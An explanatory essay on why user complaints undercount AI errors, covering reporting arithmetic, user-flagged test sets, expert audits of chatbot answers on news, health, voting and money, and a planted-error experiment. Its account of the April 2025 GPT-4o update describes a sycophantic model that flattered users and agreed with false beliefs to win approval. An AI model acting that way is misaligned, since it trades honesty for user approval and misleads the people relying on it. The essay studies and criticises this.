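# Measuring AI errors that users do not notice or report

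## Why complaints undercount AI errors

People ask AI systems about medicine, law, software and other subjects they do not know well, and some of the answers are wrong. Low ratings, flags and objections from users are easy for a developer to check, but they undercount these errors because users can object only to errors they recognise, and may not report even those. Researchers have several ways of estimating how many errors go unreported, and they disagree about which to trust.

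Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes an error of this kind. In April, Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise a 2018 paper on using poetry to talk with underserved audiences about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems that people wrote in workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It does not deal with memory or contain the 27% figure, and the summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth caught the mistake only because the paper was Illingworth's own.

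Suppose a teacher who is new to a research field asks an AI system for a statistic to use in a talk. The system replies with a well-written paragraph containing an exact but incorrect number. The teacher doesn't notice the error, thanks the system and closes the window. The conversation log then shows a satisfied user and no complaint.

### The terms

An error rate is the share of a system's output that is wrong, and it means little unless the unit is stated, because the rate depends heavily on the unit. The unit can be a claim, which is a single checkable statement, or a response, which is everything the system writes in reply to one message and usually contains many claims. If 1,000 responses contain ten claims each and 200 of the 10,000 claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 2%. If each false claim is in a different response, 200 responses contain an error and the response-level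 error rate is 20%. If the false claims are all in the same 20 responses, ten in each, the response-level rate is also 2%.

How many errors get reported depends on two further rates. The noticing rate is the share of errors that users recognise as errors. The reporting rate is the share of noticed errors that leave a trace, such as an objection in the chat, a low rating or a flag. Some traces are more useful than others. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) distinguishes three levels of objection: the user supplies the correction, identifies the problem without correcting it, or says only that the answer is wrong.

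The remaining terms come from the work of people who go looking for errors without waiting for a report.

- A user-flagged set is a test set that researchers build from conversations in which users reported an error.
- A representative sample is a set of conversations in which each kind of real use appears in its true proportion.
- A reference answer is an answer that a trusted source fixes in advance, so that someone can score a response against it.
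- An automated grader is an AI model that judges whether another model's claims are correct, often with the help of web search.
- A planted error is a mistake that researchers insert on purpose. They know where it is, so they can measure what share of such mistakes people or programs catch.

A checker, whether human or machine, can miss errors or flag correct claims. Sensitivity is the share of errors it catches, and specificity is the share of correct claims it passes. For example, a checker might review 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. If it catches 40 of the false claims, its sensitivity is 80%. If it passes 931 of the 950 correct claims, its specificity is 98%, and the other 19 are false alarms.

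### From an error to a report

The path from errors to reports fits on one line:

reports = answers × error rate × noticing rate × reporting rate + mistaken complaints

Error rate here means the response-level error rate, and a mistaken complaint is an objection to a correct answer. The following example compares two models and assumes for now that there are no mistaken complaints. Its figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Later sections cover measured rates of how often users notice and challenge errors.

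| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong answers | 6,000 (6%) | 8,000 (8%) |
| Wrong answers that users notice | 1,200 (20% of errors) | 800 (10% of errors) |
| Wrong answers that users report | 60 (5% of those noticed) | 40 (5% of those noticed) |

If a company replaced Model A with Model B, complaints would fall by a third while errors rose by a third. If it judged its models by complaints, it would mistake the change for an improvement. When users are treated as a checker, their sensitivity is the share of errors they report, which is 1% for Model A (20% × 5%) and 0.5% for Model B.

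Mistaken complaints make complaint counts even less reliable. Suppose that users of both models object to one right answer in every thousand. Model A then gets 94 mistaken complaints on top of its 60 sound ones, and Model B gets 92 on top of 40, so most complaints about each model are mistaken. A team could read all 154 of Model A's complaints and discard the mistaken ones, but it would still miss the 5,940 wrong answers that no one reported.

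The team cannot work backwards from 60 reports to the error rate without outside information. Sixty reports from 100,000 answers show that the three rates multiply to 0.06%, but many combinations give that product. If 1% of answers (1,000) are wrong, and users notice 60% of the errors and report 10% of those they notice, the team receives 60 reports. It also receives 60 if 30% of answers (30,000) are wrong, and users notice 10% of the errors and report 2% of those. If 60 reports remain after someone has removed the mistaken ones, at least 60 answers were wrong.

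Even if complaints miss most errors, their trend can still show whether errors are rising or falling, but only while the shares of errors that users notice and report hold steady. Between Model A and Model B, the error rate rises by a factor of 4/3 and the noticing rate halves, so complaints fall to 2/3 of their earlier level (4/3 × 1/2) even though errors have become more common.

### Why noticing might fall

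There is some reason to think Model B is realistic. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and more fluent. An earlier user study of AI help with software, *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), suggests how this happens. ChatGPT directed one participant to a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist in the program, and the participant continued to trust it. With another assistant, SoftAIBot, 14 of the 16 participants assumed that the model was correct because its response was well formatted. The models in that study are long out of date, but users may well still judge answers by their layout.

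People can also become less careful when an AI has a good track record. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of their use. Workers rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale. The odds that a worker reported thinking critically about the task were about half as high for each extra point of confidence. The result is a correlation based on self-reports, and critical thinking is broader than catching factual errors, so it does not show how often users notice errors. But it fits Illingworth's complaint that when mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them.

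AI errors may also be getting harder to see. In Illingworth's own use, invented references have almost stopped appearing. The errors that appear now are overclaims, where the source is real but the summary claims more than the source does, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. Overclaims are harder to notice because the reader has to open the source and understand it, whereas a search is enough to discover an invented reference.

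As models improve, users may notice a smaller share of errors, but they could also notice a larger share, for example if systems link to their sources and users follow the links. A developer cannot tell which has happened from the complaint count alone.

### Which errors get through

Complaints also give a distorted picture of the kinds of error a system makes. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that an AI model wrote on statistics exams. Some of its errors should be easy for students to spot, such as faulting a student for entering €0.30 where the expected answer was 30 cents. In eight other cases, the feedback misleadingly explained an ordinal variable (one whose categories have an order) as if it were purely nominal (one whose categories have no order). A student who is still learning the distinction would not know to object to that explanation.

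Suppose 1,000 of Model A's 6,000 errors are obvious and users notice 95% of them, while the other 5,000 are subtle and users notice 5%. Users then notice 950 obvious errors and 250 subtle ones, the same total of 1,200 as before. Obvious errors make up a sixth of all errors but nearly four-fifths of the reports. A developer who fixed every obvious error would see complaints drop by almost 80%, but 5,000 of the 6,000 errors would remain.

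Fixes that follow reports can also be limited to the exact searches reported. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) records that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, gave inaccurate and misleading advice to people with cancer and liver disease. According to Android Authority, Google removed the summaries for the specific searches people had flagged, such as one asking for the normal range for liver blood tests. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, found that a slightly different search, "lft reference range", still brought up the same incorrect summaries.

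### Why users do not challenge a wrong answer

A user may let an error stand because they lack the knowledge to address it, because they lack the time or means, or because nothing suggests that the answer needs checking. Each reason calls for a different remedy. The survey by Lee and colleagues has evidence on all three, although it asked about barriers to critical thinking in general, and a worker could name more than one barrier.

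The clearest reason users miss errors is that they don't know enough to spot them. Fifty-eight of the 319 workers described trouble inspecting the AI's responses, for instance because they did not know the field well enough. One said it is hard to tell whether the AI's answers to translation and maths problems are right. The teacher with the 27% has the same difficulty, and trying harder does not help unless the teacher consults another source.

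Other users could discover the errors but lack the means or the time. Forty-four workers mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota who used AI to save time. Another 11 did not see checking as part of their job. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking one figure takes about two minutes, which adds up over a page of figures. That estimate applies only when the user can access the source and read it.

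Other users could check the AI's output, and would if something prompted them to. Eighty-three workers described trusting or relying on the AI in a way that discouraged scrutiny, and 55 thought the task too trivial to need checking. Product design can make this worse. Google says it tells people in AI Overviews when to seek expert advice or verify what they read. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports, and Google did not deny, that the disclaimers do not appear when users first see medical advice, and that when they do appear, they are below the summary in smaller, lighter type.

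A more prominent warning would help users who had no cue to suspect an error, but it would do much less for those who believe the warning and still cannot tell whether a range for a liver test is correct.

These reasons often occur together. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users' accounts of legal advice from AI. A minority of users compared answers across models, and some asked an online community about the advice before acting on it. Far more often, the accounts did not mention verification, and people acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them. A post that doesn't mention checking is weak evidence that nobody checked, since people leave things out. Still, Owens and colleagues conclude that verification has shifted to the people least equipped to do it.

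Experts later catch some of these errors. Liver UK (2026) cites a finding that 6 in 10 UK clinicians say they have had to correct AI-generated misinformation, though this figure doesn't measure how often the AI makes errors. The developer doesn't learn about these corrections unless the patient goes back to the chat to complain.

### Credence goods

Economists studied a version of this problem long before chatbots. They classify goods by when, if ever, the buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics are well known; clothes as a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying; and wine as an experience good, which the buyer can judge only after buying or drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence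 goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example. The customer can usually tell afterwards whether the repair solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

Many AI answers are credence goods in this sense, and some are harder to judge than car repair because they have no visible result, such as whether the engine starts. The teacher can use the 27% in talks for years without anything going wrong. Other answers are more like wine, which buyers can judge once they have tried it. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reports that a farmer in Chuzhou, China, lost 24.7 acres of sesame seedlings after following a chatbot's incorrect advice on weeds and pests. Once the plants were dead, anyone could see the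 error without being an expert. Complaints will probably cover mistakes like the farmer's far better than mistakes like the teacher's.

The analogy is limited because the economics of credence goods is mostly about fraud, where an expert knows what the customer needs and may profit from selling something else. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) extends this work to AI, with experiments on whether AI experts treat their customers honestly. But complaints can undercount AI errors even without dishonesty, because users may not know enough to judge the answers.

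The methods economists used to measure how much customers were missing do carry over. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. Researchers found the gap by comparing patients, who had not complained, with people who could judge the advice. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment in Athens in which researchers set up taxi rides and measured the results. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

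### Four views on how to count

There are four main views on how to measure AI errors. Supporters of user reports hold that people with real questions supply evidence nobody else has, and developers should collect more of it and build test sets from it. Supporters of expert review want specialists to check a representative sample of conversations, whether or not the user complained. Supporters of automated checking want to run graders over real traffic, in volumes no panel of experts could read. Supporters of planted errors want to insert known mistakes and see who notices, to measure rather than guess how often people notice errors.

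## The case for counting what users report

Users often know things about their own situation that nobody else does. Someone who asks an AI system for a script can run it and see whether it works. Illingworth knew what the 2018 paper found because it was Illingworth's own work. A person or program that checks the same answers later may not have the user's files, equipment or background, and so may accept an answer the user could see was wrong.

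Reports also come from real use, so they can reveal problems that developers did not think to test for. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a failed update to ChatGPT, that its tests sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems.

Reading complaints also takes less work than reading random answers to find the same number of errors. In the invented example of Model A, users sent 154 complaints for every 100,000 answers, and 60 of those complaints (39%) identified real errors. A team that read randomly chosen answers would find errors in only 6% of them, so it would have to read about 1,000 answers to find 60 errors.

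### What users catch and an AI judge misses

Supporters also argue that users catch errors that automated checks miss. The best evidence is *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, in which Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend tested whether a user's objection helps a model repair a wrong answer. An earlier study by Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi suggested that objections were too noisy to be much use. A reward model (an AI model that scores answers) gave higher scores to answers rewritten from scratch than to answers rewritten in light of the user's objection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this scoring was flawed.

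They began with 500 difficult requests, such as software problems, maths questions and logic puzzles, and took answers to them from OpenAI's o3 model, which they assumed were correct. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four different ways, which gave 2,000 wrong answers:

- **Reversed cause.** A statement that high inflation led a central bank to raise interest rates becomes a statement that the rate rise led to the inflation.
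- **Missing detail.** A database command that deletes inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user.
- **Swapped name.** The answer tells a programmer to import the numpy library for a job that needs pandas.
- **Reversed logic.** An installation that should go ahead only for administrators goes ahead only for everyone else.

Gemini also wrote the objections, in the style of someone typing quickly on a phone. The simulated user therefore noticed every error. Annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and judged 92% of them wrong, as intended.

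The researchers also wanted objections from real people, so they took 1,000 from ShareLM, a collection of conversations between people and AI models. One AI model searched the conversations for objections, and another discarded those that reflected only the user's own tastes or circumstances, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Only 47.9% of the objections passed this filter, so counting every objection as an error would have given about twice the number that pointed to a general fault.

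Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, then revised each answer, once with the objection and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the objection.

| Model revising the answer | Errors | Fixed without the objection | Fixed with the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Reported by real users | 70% | 89% |
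| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reported by real users | 26% | 53% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives slightly different figures from its tables: 42.7% and 77.9%.)

The objections in the planted-error rows included the correction, and vaguer objections helped less. When the user identified the problem without correcting it, the share of errors fixed rose by about 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, it rose by about 3 and 10 points. For errors that reversed a cause, Gemini fixed fewer after being told only that the answer was wrong (79.6%) than after no objection (84.8%).

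Don-Yehiya and colleagues next showed Gemini 3.1 Pro two revisions of each answer, one written with the objection and one without, and asked which was better. For answers with planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had revised, the judge preferred the version written without the objection 37.8% of the time and the version written with it 27.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. The judge may have been right, because both versions could have fixed the error and the one written without the objection could have been better in other ways.

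To find clear mistakes by the judge, the researchers looked only at cases where the version written with the objection fixed the error and the other version did not. A good judge should always choose the fixed version. With Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose it in 54.6% of 205 cases with planted errors and 34% of 215 cases from real users. It did better with Qwen's revisions, choosing the fixed version in 80.9% of 574 cases with planted errors and 54% of 274 cases from real users.

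Style seems to be part of the explanation. Revisions written without the objection made more changes to tone and layout and fewer to content, and the judge seems to have favoured the changes in style. It could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed, preferring o3's original answer to the altered copy at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error.

Models also tend to overlook the same errors when judging answers as when writing them. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair unaided, but only 72.2% for errors it had repaired only after an objection. If this holds more widely, a developer that checks a model's answers with a similar model will miss some of the errors its users have found.

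The results for planted errors are more reliable than the results for real users. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the AI judge agreed with human annotators on whether a revision had dealt with the objection. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors, which is high, but only 0.24 for real conversations. The 89%, the 70% and the 34% all depend on the judge's verdicts, so they are rough at best. Real users can also object to a correct answer, and if the model then changes it, the judge may count the new error as a successful fix.

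The study is also weaker evidence about automated graders than its title suggests. Its pairwise judge had to choose the answer that better met the user's needs, considering clarity and tone as well as accuracy. An automated grader that checks each claim against the web might catch more of the errors. Because every case began with an objection, the study shows how useful a report can be but not what share of errors users report.

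### How OpenAI tests models on flagged conversations

OpenAI builds test sets from user reports. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document released with the model, the company takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and tests the new model on them. It measures how often the new response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one.

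Suppose, for example, that a developer's test set included Illingworth's conversation. A new model that left out the 27% figure but still got the year wrong would avoid the flagged error, but its response would still count as containing an error.

The table below gives results for five models. They come from OpenAI's launch posts *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its announcement of GPT-5.4, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the Astra card. "Hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as fact.

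| New model | Compared with | Result on user-flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier models | Hallucinations down 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false; responses 18% less likely to contain any error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Inaccurate claims down 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer factual errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |
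| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer factual errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |

The two figures for GPT-5.4 differ because a response with three false claims still counts as wrong after the model removes two of them. A company that published only the larger figure could make the same improvement look nearly twice as large as if it had published only the smaller one.

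All the percentages in the table are relative. A 37.3% reduction could mean that the share of false claims fell from 50% to about 31%, or from 10% to about 6%. Even the underlying rates would not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, because the set contains only conversations in which an earlier model made an error serious enough for a user to object. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than the true rates, and warns that they "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

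OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", which is easy to confuse with these figures. Astra scored 4.2% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The benchmark appears to measure how often a model makes false claims about its own capabilities, not errors that users flag. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed Astra's score to 2% on launch day and had restored the 4.2% by the next day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. OpenAI's description of the user-flagged test is also brief. It does not explain how the company selects from the conversations that users flag, or who or what decides that a claim is false.

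### What a user-flagged set can show

User reports are well suited to checking whether known errors come back. Software developers similarly turn each bug report into a test and run all the tests before every release. If users reported last year that a model gave the wrong normal range for a liver test, the developer can check that the new model gives the right one without knowing how common the error was.

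Comparing two models on the set of reported errors is harder, because the errors may have come from the older model. For example, two models might each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with only 20 of those questions in common. Users flag 50 of the older model's errors, and the developer tests both models on those 50 questions. If the older model repeats its answers, it gets all 50 wrong, while the newer model gets about 10 wrong. The newer model seems to make 80% fewer errors, even though both are equally accurate on the full 1,000 questions.

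OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of "prior models", so outsiders can't tell how much this effect contributes to its results. The effect is probably weaker than in the example, since models from the same company are likely to share many of their errors. OpenAI could check by waiting until users have also flagged errors in the newer model, then testing both models on those conversations.

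A more basic limit is that a conversation enters the set only if a user noticed something wrong. Checkers look for any error in the new responses, so they can still find some that users missed. In Illingworth's case, they might catch the wrong year even if the user had flagged only the 27%. But if every user misses an error and has no other reason to flag the conversation, the error can't enter the set, and a model could get much worse at such questions without its score changing.

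### The GPT-4o update

Ratings can also mislead a developer when users like an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. This happened with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

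User ratings influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so its account does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

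Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and most of the company's other tests looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later described this as the wrong call. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

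The episode was mostly about the model's manner, but the same thing can happen with factual errors. If a user believes something false and the model agrees, the answer is wrong and the user has no reason to object. A sycophantic model could therefore make more errors and receive fewer complaints, like Model B in the earlier example. A thumbs-up shows that the user was pleased, which is weak evidence that the answer was correct.

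User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o. A report that names a specific error differs from a thumbs-up because a developer can check it. The GPT-4o episode is a strong argument against training or releasing models on the basis of approval, but a much weaker one against collecting specific reports.

### Combining reports with other signals

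The usual reply to these problems is to use reports alongside other evidence. After withdrawing the update, for example, OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to hold back a release over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when users in a trial liked the model. It also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Tracking satisfaction over time may help with flattery, which people can tire of, but not with errors that users never discover, like the teacher's 27%.

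OpenAI's results for its Instant models show why more than one test is useful. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on questions in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, but 37.3% fewer on user-flagged conversations. For GPT-5.3 Instant without web access, the reductions were 19.7% on high-stakes questions and 9.6% on flagged conversations. A company that looked only at the high-stakes questions would have overestimated how much it had improved on the errors its users were reporting. OpenAI has also tested models on approximately representative samples of ChatGPT conversations, which is more relevant to the case for automated checking.

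Developers can also use reports to decide which errors to look for with other methods. Once a report shows that an error exists, a developer can search a representative sample for the same error to find out how common it is. When a user flagged the liver test summaries, for example, Google could have checked whether other wordings of the search produced the same wrong range.

The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that AI models could do much of this work. When the judge had an objection that explained a planted error, it largely agreed with human annotators about whether a revision had fixed the error. Without the objection, when choosing between two revisions, it often chose the one that still contained the error. A model that is poor at finding an error unaided may therefore be good at recognising it once a user has pointed it out. But a search of this kind can count only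 the types of error that somebody has already reported.

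## The case for having experts check a sample

Experts can look for errors that no user has reported. On 29 May 2025, the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer contained three quotations, each linked to its supposed sources. A journalist who checked them found that two were apparently invented and that Perplexity had changed the wording of the third. Most people asking that question would have had no reason to doubt the quotations.

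If experts check a representative sample of answers, the share they find wrong directly estimates the error rate, no matter how few errors users notice or report. In the earlier example, experts who read enough answers from Model A and Model B would see the error rate rise from 6% to 8%, even though complaints fell.

### How an audit works

The check on Perplexity was part of a large audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes the method.

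The organisers first chose 30 questions that audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They preferred questions that most of the participating broadcasters had covered, and did not consider how difficult each question was.

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries then put the 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat each time. One broadcaster did this in two languages, so there were 23 sets of answers and a possible total of 2,760 answers (30 × 4 × 23). Refusals, technical failures and staff absences reduced this to 2,709.

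To grade the answers, 271 journalists used a rubric, which is a written set of scoring rules. It had five criteria:

- whether the facts and quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster
- whether it gave enough context for a non-expert

For each criterion, the journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

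Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence. This second check probably did more to remove false alarms than to find errors the first journalist had missed.

### Do the experts agree?

Two experts can grade the same answer differently, so many audits give each answer to several people and measure how well they agree. In *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT* (2024), three investigators independently scored chatbots' answers about appendicitis on 16 criteria without knowing which chatbot had written them. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

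The percentage of answers on which two experts agree can overstate their agreement, because some of it may be due to chance. If each expert flags 10% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two experts each flag 10% of answers and agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is only moderate agreement.

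The EBU and BBC's account of their methods gives no such figure. Results differed widely between broadcasters, with significant issues in 26% of one set of answers and 67% of another. For accuracy alone, the range was 8% to 40%. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some journalists may have been stricter. The organisers gave everyone the same definitions and examples but accept that differences in interpretation probably contributed. They could have tested this by having every broadcaster grade some of the same answers in translation.

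### What the journalists found

45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The most common was poor sourcing (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Including minor issues, 81% of answers had at least one issue.

Many of the inaccuracies would have been hard for a user to spot. Perplexity told the Czech broadcaster that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law does not regulate it. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, but the new law covered only their sale and supply. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006.

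The sourcing figure needs more caution because it depends heavily on one assistant. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined. The prompts may also have raised the figure. Each broadcaster asked the assistant to use its own material where possible, as in "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction. Few ordinary users would give such an instruction, so Gemini might make these unsupported credits less often in normal use.

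Accuracy varied much less between assistants, from 18% to 22%, but results depended on the question. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists graded thousands of answers, but to only 30 questions, so a different selection of questions could have changed the overall result noticeably.

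The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but it would not have prevented a general tendency to judge all four harshly.

### Health, voting and money

Other audits have covered subjects where a wrong answer can do more direct harm. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), published in BMJ Open, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots. The questions resembled common searches but were meant to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, gives examples such as "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Does 5G cause cancer?"

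Two experts in each field rated the answers, calling an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training towards ineffective treatment or harm. They judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of questions may have made problems look more common than they are in ordinary use.

Shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, the US public radio network, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Part of the evidence came from a test of seven AI services commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis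 Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

The project collected 151,872 answers, but the 13.9% comes from a smaller October sample. In its announcement, the nonprofit did not give the size of that sample or say whether people or software graded it, so the result is harder to assess than the news and health audits. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface with those from the website and found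 them similar.

Saturn, a British company that supplies AI and other technology to financial advice firms, ran the financial audit. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each because a model's answers can vary. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time. Randall does not say who wrote the questions or graded the answers, and Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable.

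| Subject | Systems | Source of the questions | Answers graded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, May–June 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity | Audience searches | 2,709 | 45% had a significant issue |
| Health, February 2025 | ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 | Researchers, aiming to provoke errors | 250 | 49.6% were problematic |
| Voting, October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google autocomplete | Not given in the announcement | 13.9% were wrong or outdated |
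| Money, published September 2026 | 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini | Saturn's set of 121 questions | More than 10,000 | 57% failed |

The audits used different systems and questions, and counted different things as failures, so their results do not show that chatbots are four times as unreliable on money as on voting.

### When an issue is not a false statement

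Critics object that audits often count many problems other than false statements. Several audits publish both a broad and a narrow figure, which differ widely. The table also includes a study by the company Forum AI, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | Broad figure | Narrow figure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | 45% had any significant issue | 20% had a significant inaccuracy |
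| Innovating for the Public Good, all election questions | 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim | 5.1% had a clear factual error |
| Forum AI, elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | Nearly 36% had a factual error |

Saturn's 57% failure rate also combines different kinds of failure. Of the failures, 55.5% were answers that left something out, 6.1% involved invented rules and 2.3% involved outdated ones. If each failure had one cause, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete, 3.5% because they contained an invented rule and 1.3% because a rule was out of date. A headline that chatbots get financial questions wrong most of the time doesn't convey these differences.

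Auditors can reply that omissions also mislead people. Someone might read an accurate explanation of a tax allowance that omits the deadline, and lose the money. Users are especially unlikely to notice an omission because they have no claim on the page to doubt. This is a good reason to record omissions, but auditors should report them separately. The relevant figure from the news audit for the response-level error rate is closer to 20% than to 45%.

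Auditors can also grade errors by severity. Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and judged that 5.9% of answers could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026), a study of advice about a wrist injury, 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice.

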